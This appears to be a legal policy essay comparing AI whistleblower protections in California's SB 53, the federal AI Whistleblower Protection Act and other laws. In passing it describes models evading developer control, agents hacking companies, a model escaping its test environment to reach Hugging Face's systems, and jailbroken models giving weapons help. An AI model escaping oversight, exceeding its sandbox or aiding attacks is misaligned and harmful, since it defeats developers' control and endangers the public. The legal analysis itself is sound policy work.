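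SB 53 does not define "specific and substantial danger." If an employee has good grounds to fear a catastrophe, the danger is surely substantial, so that word probably adds little, but "specific" could matter more. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired were worried about new designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. For section 1107.1 to cover that worry, they would have to explain how such a design could lead to a model escaping control and killing people on a large scale. A general sense that the company was losing its ability to supervise its models would probably not be specific enough.

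The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

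The model need not be the only cause of the harm, as long as the company's work on it would "materially contribute." But the Institute for Law & AI reads the list as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, however large the scale. An employee might argue that a criminal who gives a model one instruction and then leaves it alone is not meaningfully supervising it. If a court disagreed, this clause would not protect her for warning that a model was about to become an excellent tool for criminal hackers.

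The harm must also arise from a single incident. The Institute doubts that this would cover a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Financial losses are similarly unclear. If a company's agents could escape control and steal $2 million from each of a thousand businesses, the total would be $2 billion, but SB 53 does not specify whether that is one incident or a thousand. The drafters presumably wanted to separate catastrophes from the accumulated harm that any widely used product does over the years. The rule does that, but it fits AI rather badly because software can do the same thing in a thousand places at once.

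Finally, the California Legislature excluded risks from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from another source. The company that released the biologically dangerous model might argue that everything in its answers was already in published papers. The tester would have to reply that assembling scattered papers into a usable plan, and correcting the user's mistakes along the way, is a different kind of help. The Committee similarly saw frontier models as new because they can put together information about deadly pathogens and guide the user through making one, whereas a search engine can direct someone to the information.

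SB 53 also excludes a fall in the value of a company's equity, harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, is concerned about the last exclusion. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she points out that the government's atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people and damaged their health. A state's limited power over federal operations, especially secret ones, is a good reason for California not to try to stop such activity, but a weaker reason for letting a private company fire an employee who warns a federal authority about it.

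### Explosives and 49 deaths

LawAI tested the early draft of SB 53 against a hypothetical case. A company's internal tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The company keeps the results secret and publishes false statements about them. LawAI concluded that the draft would probably not have protected an employee who reported this.

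The final text leads to the same result. A bomb in a crowded station could kill far more than 50 people in a single incident, and the employee might have excellent evidence that the model would help someone build it. But a conventional bomb is not one of the listed weapons, a human would carry out the attack, and the model would still be under its user's control. SB 53's ban on false statements doesn't help her either, because it covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, and this danger doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If the model had given equally good help with a nerve agent, she would have been protected in reporting it to the attorney general.

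The drafters have a reason for the distinction. Newsom's expert panel advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each listed cause represents a capability that used to require expert-level knowledge. Terrorists, by contrast, have long built bombs without AI.

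However, SB 53 already addresses marginal risk by excluding publicly accessible information. If a model only repeats what is in old manuals, the exclusion leaves the warning unprotected. The list of causes therefore affects the explosives case only when the model offers something the manuals don't, which is when an official would most want the warning.

The employee might also be able to sue under California's common law. Luskin argues that it already gives AI employees significant rights when an employer fires them in violation of public policy, without SB 53's heavy burdens. SB 53's remedies add to those in other state laws, so failing to meet section 1107.1 would not by itself prevent her from suing. But she would be relying on a judge's view of public policy, which she couldn't know before she spoke.

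The other test is the Institute for Law & AI's example of a risk of 49 deaths. As SB 53 is worded, this would not be serious enough to report to the government, even if a large developer was doing nothing about it, because the text requires "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries. But an event that killed 49 people would almost always seriously injure a few others, so the example is stronger if it means 49 deaths and serious injuries combined.

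Any numerical threshold looks arbitrary in cases close to it, and nobody can forecast casualties exactly. The threshold hardly matters for some dangers. For example, an employee with good grounds to think that a model would help someone release an infectious pathogen will usually have good grounds to fear more than 50 casualties. The threshold matters more for medium-sized dangers, which include most of what has happened so far. OpenAI's agents hacked into companies in the summer of 2026, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies had caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Section 1107.1 would not have protected an employee for accurately predicting those attacks unless she had grounds to expect much greater harm.

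The Institute regards the threshold as unprecedented. Luskin similarly points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, protects whistleblowers regardless of how much money is involved. Luskin also expects companies to exploit every qualification in court, which would make lawsuits long and expensive. The drafters could answer that employees only need reasonable cause for their belief, a test the Institute itself describes as friendly to whistleblowers.

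Industry groups thought the definition was vague too. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that it lacked clear and objective thresholds and left whistleblowers room to interpret it subjectively. A billion dollars is a clear enough threshold, but the employee has to compare it with a guess about a disaster that hasn't happened. The figure also gives both sides another point to dispute in a legal case.

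### Which employees are covered

Only covered employees, those with responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, can use section 1107.1. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but that the definition could be read in very different ways. A theft of model weights that leads to loss of property is a critical safety incident under this part of SB 53, so a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and the courts may have to decide which reading applies.

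The California Legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors employees. The notice requirement also helps them. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgment. A company that has sent an employee the written notice will struggle to persuade a judge that she was never covered. But the company decides who gets the notice, and an employee who doesn't get one may conclude that she has no protection.

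The definition also creates a strange mismatch between which employees are covered and which of their warnings are protected. Take a security engineer whose job is to prevent thefts of model weights. If a theft could injure even one person, preventing it is part of what makes her a covered employee. But if she tells the attorney general that such a theft is likely, section 1107.1 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that it could lead to a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI lists the lack of protection for warnings about lesser incidents among SB 53's weaknesses. This omission is hard to defend, because the drafters had already decided that these incidents were serious enough for companies to report once they happened.

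The law uses critical safety incidents to identify which jobs it covers. A covered employee can warn of a catastrophe before anything has gone wrong. Luskin misreads the law in objecting that employees shouldn't have to wait for such dramatic events before they can blow the whistle.

Her complaint about the people left out is stronger. She mentions contractors, consultants, external auditors, and employees whose work does not directly address these risks. For example, an engineer trying to make training more efficient could discover a dangerous ability before the safety team tests for it. The drafters might expect him to tell a covered colleague, who could then go to the attorney general. But if the company has broken no law, neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects the engineer even for telling that colleague.

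Excluding outside testers is even harder to justify on grounds of expertise. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee acknowledged that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection after the September amendments. Some of them may understand the danger better than any of the company's employees. A company could object that it has less control over what outsiders do with its secrets, but it chose to give them access, and the limits on who may receive a report could also apply to outsiders.

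Luskin is also unsure what a successful whistleblower would get. SB 53 provides for attorney's fees and for court orders against retaliation. A judge considering a temporary order must take into account how refusing it would discourage other employees, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. But SB 53 does not mention back pay or compensatory or punitive damages, and Luskin notes that it still allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI, however, expects that whistleblowers could recover damages. SB 53 lends this view some support by providing that its remedies add to those in other laws.

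The biological-weapon tester has a good claim under section 1107.1, and before 2026 she would have had no statutory claim in California. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that internet freedom advocates consider SB 53 so watered down that it no longer protects whistleblowers effectively. The tester's case shows that this criticism goes too far, though it is fairer for people whose jobs are less obviously covered or who fear less extreme harm.

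It will take time to learn how employees use the section. The public records exemption keeps their reports out of public view, and the attorney general's annual summaries, which must be anonymized and aggregated, don't begin until 2027. Those summaries may show how many people came forward, but they can't show how many stayed silent because they doubted that the danger they saw was large enough or that their job was covered.

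### The threshold in later bills

Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions and thresholds closely track California's. Legislators amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect employees from retaliation when they disclose violations of the new law in good faith, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Developers must also notify employees of their rights, as McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains. The catastrophic threshold matters less to an Illinois whistleblower than to a Californian one, because the general act already protects employees in every industry who warn of serious dangers and sets no minimum number of deaths.

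Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that its definition of catastrophic risk has no single-incident rule. That omission does little for whistleblowers, because the draft protects employees from retaliation only for reporting violations of federal AI laws. The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If a court decided that section 1107.1 was such a law, Californians would lose its protection for warnings about catastrophic risks that break no law. In return, the draft would protect them only for reporting violations.

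Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes the resemblance to SB 53 and adds that developers would have to maintain whistleblower protections.

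Anthropic says the bill represents the proposals in a policy framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026). There, Anthropic recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but does not apply it to whistleblowers. It proposes anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors to raise compliance concerns or "serious public safety risks." It would also forbid retaliation against anyone who reports "in good faith" to the government or another appropriate recipient. If the bill keeps this wording, the standard for warning about a model will be much lower than the high standard for stopping one.

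That would improve on SB 53, which uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk for the company's duties and for the employee's protection. Blocking a model by mistake could cost a company a great deal of money and deprive its customers of a useful product, so it makes sense to demand evidence of an enormous danger first. A mistaken report does much less harm, because the official who receives it can look into it and take no further action.

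Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so employees in California, New York and Illinois would have fewer state violations to report.

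## Protecting warnings of any substantial and specific danger

The danger standard would protect the employee in the explosives example, whom SB 53 does not protect. She would need to reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but she wouldn't have to identify a law that was broken, trace the harm to a listed cause, or estimate whether there would be more than 50 casualties.

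### The argument for the danger standard

Supporters stress that Congress has protected federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger since at least the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that courts have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe. The government, as an employer, has therefore followed this rule for decades. If a federal laboratory can function while its scientists are free to report lawful dangers, an AI company probably can too.

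The standard also suits what an employee is likely to know. The biological-weapon tester knows what information she got from the model and how easily she got around its safeguards. The number of deaths would depend on who used the model, what they released and how quickly doctors noticed, which she can predict no better than anyone else. A casualty threshold makes her protection depend on that prediction, while the danger standard requires only a rough judgment that the danger is serious.

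Harms that build up gradually are another reason to drop the threshold. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, imagines an employee disclosing that some AI models can make users emotionally attached to them and contribute to psychotic episodes. These episodes happen to one person at a time, so they would rarely add up to a single incident with more than 50 casualties. Gantt thinks they are "certainly" a substantial and specific danger to public health. That seems too confident if the employee only has a hunch, but she would have a good case if the company's own records showed these episodes happening. The model in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example could do tens of millions of dollars in damage, which is also far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold.

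The sponsors of the federal bill want this information themselves. Senator Grassley, quoted in MeriTalk, called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the industry. Bullock and Arnold add that the companies give up very little, because they only have to refrain from punishing people who take a warning to an appropriate recipient. They don't have to delay a product or adopt any particular safety practice.

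However, an employee who correctly predicted an incident would not always be protected. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model would break out of its test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. She would still have to explain why this endangered the public and not just one company's servers. She could argue that a model able to do this could also break into a hospital's systems, and a court might well accept that.

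### The wording in American and British law

Several laws and bills protect warnings about lawful dangers, and they differ in how serious the danger must be.

| Law or bill | The danger | What the worker must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act (most federal civil servants) | "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | Reasonable belief |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | An employer's activity, policy or practice that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |
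| Illinois Whistleblower Act | "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | Good-faith belief |
| Colorado HB25-1212, a 2025 bill on AI developers | "substantial risk to public safety or security" | Reasonable cause to believe |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43B | Someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered | Reasonable belief, including that the disclosure is in the public interest |
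| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill | A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | Reasonable belief |

Until 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law protected employees only if they reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger. The legislature then rewrote the section to protect reports of either a violation or such a danger, so an employee who warns of a danger is now protected without having to identify a law that the employer has broken.

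The Illinois text covers dangers to the company's own employees as well as to the public. Its belief test requires good faith, while most of the others require reasonable belief. Bullock and Arnold cite the Illinois and Colorado wording, along with the federal act, as evidence that legislatures usually tie this kind of protection to how serious and likely the danger is.

The Colorado bill left out "specific" and used "risk" instead of "danger." Its protection would also apply "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law." The three safety researchers OpenAI fired might have found this standard easier to meet, because they could describe the risk of losing oversight of a new kind of model more readily than a particular disaster.

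The British section has the lowest threshold for the size of the danger. It covers danger to a single person and does not require the danger to be "substantial" or "specific." The worker must still believe that someone is at least likely to be endangered, but this is easier to show than likely injury. The section matters for AI because Google DeepMind is based in London. British law compensates for the low threshold partly by imposing stricter conditions on workers who take their concerns outside the company.

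### What the federal bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as practically anyone in business who pays for work, so it would apply well beyond the companies that build frontier models. Workers could report to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) uses the same definitions.

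The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." It defines an AI security vulnerability as any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. This threshold is very low, because the lapse doesn't have to be serious, nobody has to have exploited it, and the employee doesn't have to show that a theft would hurt anyone. If a security engineer found that former contractors could still log in to the server that holds her company's newest model, she could tell the FBI, and the company could not punish her for it.

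The security clause applies only to technology at or near the state of the art, so the engineer would have to judge whether last year's model still counts. Bullock and Arnold read it as covering the theft of algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. The coverage of algorithmic secrets is less certain, because the bill defines the technology as an "artificial system," and a written training method may not be one. The clause also concerns people getting hold of a model, so the flaw that let OpenAI's model leave its test environment probably wouldn't count unless it could also have let someone obtain the model.

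An AI violation can be a violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The word "use" makes this broad enough that it would cover a hospital clerk who reports that her employer is using AI to file false Medicare claims. State laws don't count, so the bill would not protect someone for reporting a breach of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

An AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This clause protects warnings about lawful conduct. Oddly, the bill requires more of an employee who reports that a model can help kill people than of one who reports a weak password. The first needs grounds to believe both that the danger is substantial and that the company has handled it badly, while the second only needs to think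 that a theft is possible. The drafters may have reasoned that a security lapse is nearly always the company's fault, whereas a dangerous ability can emerge in a model even when everyone has been careful.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and have a jury trial. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers her legal costs, among other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

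Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim. That period applies to the lawsuit, but the employee has to complain to the Department of Labor first. The bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from an aviation safety statute that allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six years could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the chance to sue.

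### Warnings given before the company can respond

Suppose the biological-weapon tester gets her results on Monday morning and emails them to her manager that afternoon. On Tuesday he fires her for putting them in writing. The bill would protect her for reporting a failure to respond appropriately, but when she sent the email, the company had only just learned of the danger and had not yet failed to respond.

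The reasonable-belief test doesn't solve this problem. She can be wrong about whether the company failed, but she has to believe that it did. If the company's lawyer asked her under oath whether she believed this when she sent the email, she would probably have to say no. Firing her was a terrible response to the danger, but it came after the email, and whether the bill protects her depends on what she reported.

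A court could rule either way. If the company had known for months that its models were getting close to this ability, her lawyer could argue that its failure began when it trained a new one without better safeguards. The bill also protects reports to supervisors, and a judge might doubt that Congress meant to protect an employee's second conversation with her manager but not her first. But the bill describes the colleagues who may receive a report as people with authority to deal with "the misconduct," which suggests that the drafters were thinking of something the company had already done wrong.

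A cautious lawyer would therefore advise an employee to raise the danger inside the company, keep a record of the answer, and go to the government only if the answer looked inadequate. This advice is reasonable for a slow-moving problem but bad if the company plans to release the model within days. The law also might not protect the initial report. The bill protects the earliest warnings least clearly, although they are often the most useful.

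A legislature might reasonably want to give the company a chance to fix the problem. New York does this with a separate rule, which normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger. The law also protects her first report to a supervisor, so her protection doesn't depend on the company's failure to fix the problem. This seems better than making that failure part of the definition of what she may report.

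### AIWI and CARMA's amendments

Two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out the nonprofits' case in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They consider the wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and argue that it would make the employee establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They also argue that it is unclear what counts as "appropriate," and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

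They somewhat overstate the burden. The employee would need a reasonable belief in both the danger and the failure, but she would not have to prove that either was real. A cosmetic response would not defeat her claim if she had good reasons to think it inadequate, and a response that the company had kept from her should not count against her. But the company could still make her argue about whether its response was adequate, which would take time and money. Suppose it had added a filter that blocked nine out of ten dangerous requests. The parties could spend months disputing whether nine out of ten was appropriate, even if they agreed that the model was dangerous.

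Gitau and colleagues allow that the wording may have been a benign drafting choice, which seems likely. The bill protects reports of "conduct" that the employee believes to be a "violation," and a danger by itself is neither, so the drafters may have added the failure to make the sentence work. If Congress deleted the phrase, the bill would clearly protect the tester's Monday email. Employees could also report dangers that their company was already handling well, but an official who received such a report could ask the company what it was doing.

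They also want the bill to cover violations of state law that relate to AI, and to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. They point out that otherwise a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules would have no federal protection. This gap is less serious for employees in California, because section 1102.5 already protects them when they report such a breach. The amendment would do more for contractors, and for people who work for a California-regulated company in a state with weak whistleblower laws.

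Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who help a colleague make a disclosure, and people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. This wording is better than that of Section 1102.5, which doesn't mention reasonable belief when it protects refusals. But it still protects refusals only on grounds of lawbreaking. An engineer told to release a dangerous model could report the danger under the amended bill, but if the release was lawful, the company could fire him for refusing. This limit is defensible because a refusal can stop a project by itself, whereas a report leaves the decision with someone else.

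*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the same two organizations, recommends New York's danger wording as the best model. If a legislature insists on a casualty threshold like SB 53's, the guide recommends at least dropping the list of causes. It also recommends explicitly protecting warnings an employee gives as part of her job. Section 1102.5 provides this protection, but the federal bill does not.

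In their remaining amendments, Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would protect outside evaluators, who often test a model under a partnership between their organization and the developer. Because the developer is not their employer, it could legally retaliate against them. The amendments would also include equity in double back pay and forbid companies to impose agreements that discourage reporting, since many employees don't know that such agreements are unenforceable. They would protect some disclosures to the public as well, although Ganz and Koch advised against this in the same month because it has no American precedent.

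### Objections and replies

Industry groups called a similar phrase in SB 53 subjective, even though that law attaches a casualty threshold to it. Without a threshold, more depends on how the phrase is interpreted. Managers at an AI company hear many worries about unreleased models and can't easily tell which ones a judge would count as a substantial and specific danger.

Gitau and colleagues reply that courts have been interpreting these words for three decades. That helps, though the cases come from government workplaces and don't explain what an appropriate response would be. A better reply is that managers who are unsure whether a warning qualifies can comply by not punishing the person who gave it. The uncertainty is still a problem when they want to dismiss that person for something else, such as poor work, because they may have to persuade a court that the warning was not the reason.

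Vagueness is harder on the employee, who risks her career if she guesses wrong about what is protected. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill probably won't protect reports of "highly speculative future harms," but they don't say how to tell which harms are too speculative. The fired OpenAI researchers wouldn't need to estimate casualties under the bill, but they would still have trouble showing that the danger was "specific," as they would under SB 53.

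Companies also worry about keeping their secrets. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill would not protect an employee who leaked to a competitor, because it covers only disclosures about certain subjects made inside the company or to officials.

This reply is right about rivals but barely covers what happens after an official receives a report. Under the bill, an employee could take confidential test results to any member of Congress, and it does not require the member to keep them secret. It also has nothing like SB 53's safeguards for confidential reports. Bullock and Arnold had themselves urged California to set up a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures. Congress could add something similar without narrowing what employees may report.

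Trade secret law also creates a problem for the employee. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information. It overrides contracts, including nondisclosure agreements, but does not mention trade secret statutes, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. If an employee gave secret test results to an official about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that she had violated trade secret law, so her act was not lawful. A court might reject this argument because of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

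The last objection is that nobody in the federal government could do much with the warning. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows more about testing frontier models than any other federal office. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) explains that the center sees unreleased models only because the companies have agreed to show them. It may not count as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under the bill, because it doesn't regulate anyone. Ganz and Koch strongly favor whistleblower protection, but they think it is equally important to have an agency with the power to act on reports. They also want such agencies to have technical expertise and deadlines for replying, but the bill provides no such power, expertise or deadlines.

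Bullock and Arnold cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, as a sign of how useful insiders' reports can be even in a well-regulated industry. But the SEC can punish the companies it hears about and pay for good information, and an official who learned of a lawful AI danger could do neither under this bill. He could question the company, warn other parts of the government, or tell Congress that it needed a new law. These powers are modest, but the government would still be much better off knowing about the danger. Congress may add to these powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to let the government stop the release of an unsafe model and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. With a duty of care in federal law, many dangers that are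 now lawful could become violations, and the bill would protect reports of them without any argument about appropriate responses.

### Progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced the House version the same day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, a bill tracker still listed the committee referral as the latest action (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

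That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of getting a vote. They praised the amendment for covering contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still pressing in November to add chip export controls to the year-end defense bill. It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment.

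In late September, Grassley also asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure is quick, but any one senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains in covering a different bill. The attempt apparently failed, since the bill was still pending in early November. It is unclear whether anyone objected openly, or why.

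If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley's party will no longer control the Senate. But half of the original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so the proposal may survive the change better than most.

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of a much larger package, the Great American AI Act. Strangely, Obernolte put the violation standard in this draft after sponsoring the danger standard a year earlier. He and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could recombine the bills for a vote in December (Saxena (2026),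 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Saxena reports. However, a summary that Trahan issued on November 19 says more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile, and how much of SB 53 survives could depend on which is right.

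If federal duties replaced those in SB 53, Californians who reported a breach of the federal duties would probably still be protected, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law too. A ban on state AI laws would threaten protection for warnings about dangers that break no law more in California than in New York and Illinois. California protects these warnings in a law written for AI developers, while the other two states protect them in general whistleblower statutes, which the ban would probably not affect. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not override any state law, so employees could use whichever protection was stronger.

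## Protecting any risk concern raised in good faith

Even the danger standard leaves out many of AI employees' worries. Suppose an engineer thinks her company is rushing its safety tests but can't say what will go wrong as a result. She has no "specific" danger to report. The broadest position would protect her anyway, as long as she is sincere.

### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for protection this broad. The open letter appeared on June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox story about OpenAI's exit agreements. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee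 of either company to give his name. Three eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that until governments oversee AI companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and ordinary whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

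1. The company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risk, or take away vested pay because of it.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
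4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories did not define a "risk-related concern." The risks they mentioned range from deeper inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to human extinction after people lose control of AI systems. They set no minimum size for the harm and did not say what the employee must believe. Read literally, their principles would protect even a warning that the employee knew to be false. They surely did not intend this, so the obvious minimum to add is a requirement of good faith.

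They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to raise their concerns publicly.

LawAI says the controversy over the exit agreements helped bring about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the bill's sponsors left many concerns about risk unprotected.

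### Why honesty might be enough

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, advised Kokotajlo and other signatories without charge. In June 2024 he told Gazetteer SF that he wanted former OpenAI employees to be free "to identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with." After SB 53 became law, he said he would have preferred a good-faith test, under which an honest belief is enough, calling it a "much simpler standard for a techie to be able to rely upon" (Booth, 2025, *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*).

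The argument for protecting any concern raised in good faith is that an employee has to decide whether to speak long before a judge looks at her reasons. When she decides, she knows whether she is sincere, but she can't know what the judge will think of her reasons.

A good-faith test would be less simple in court than Lessig suggests. A judge can't see into an employee's mind, so the company's lawyer would still ask what her fear was based on, and weak reasons would make her look insincere. The reasonable-belief test already protects reasonable mistakes, so switching to good faith would mainly help two groups: employees whose beliefs are sincere but unreasonable, and employees whose beliefs are reasonable but hard to explain to a judge who knows little about AI. The case for the change is much stronger for the second group, which could be large because experts in the field disagree about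 what the evidence shows.

The reasonable-belief test common in whistleblower law requires more than a good-faith belief or concern. SB 53 does too, though Luskin objects that this departs from standard whistleblower law.

Another argument for the broad position is that a danger may first appear as a pattern that no single employee can see. Suppose an engineer notices that her company has cut a test from two weeks to four days. A colleague learns that managers have transferred an employee who raised objections, and a third finds that they have switched off a monitoring tool to save computing power. Each event has a plausible innocent explanation, and none of these employees could point to a substantial and specific danger. But an official who heard from all three might have good reason to ask questions.

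Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. *AI Employees Should Have a “Right To Warn” About Looming Trouble* (Kantrowitz, 2024) attributed the departures of its safety staff to unease about process rather than a secret, unsafe breakthrough. This kind of concern frustrated journalists. On the day the letter came out, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo, pressed for examples on a podcast, said his confidentiality agreement made it tricky to give any, but that public information was enough to understand the dangers.

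His difficulty helps explain why he wanted more freedom to speak. However, if public information is enough, employees have less need to reveal anything confidential. The argument from patterns also works only if the same person receives all the reports. If one employee tells a regulator, another tells a journalist and a third tells the board, each recipient may have only a single ambiguous fact. The argument is therefore a good one for protecting vague concerns that employees bring to a central office, but a weaker one for protecting them everywhere.

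### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy, dated January 2026, lets employees report nearly as much as the signatories wanted (OpenAI, 2026). Its category of "AI Safety Concerns" covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include misleading outputs, gaps in launch processes and emerging risks from new capabilities. The category would cover the engineer who thinks the tests are rushed. Contractors and interns can use the policy too.

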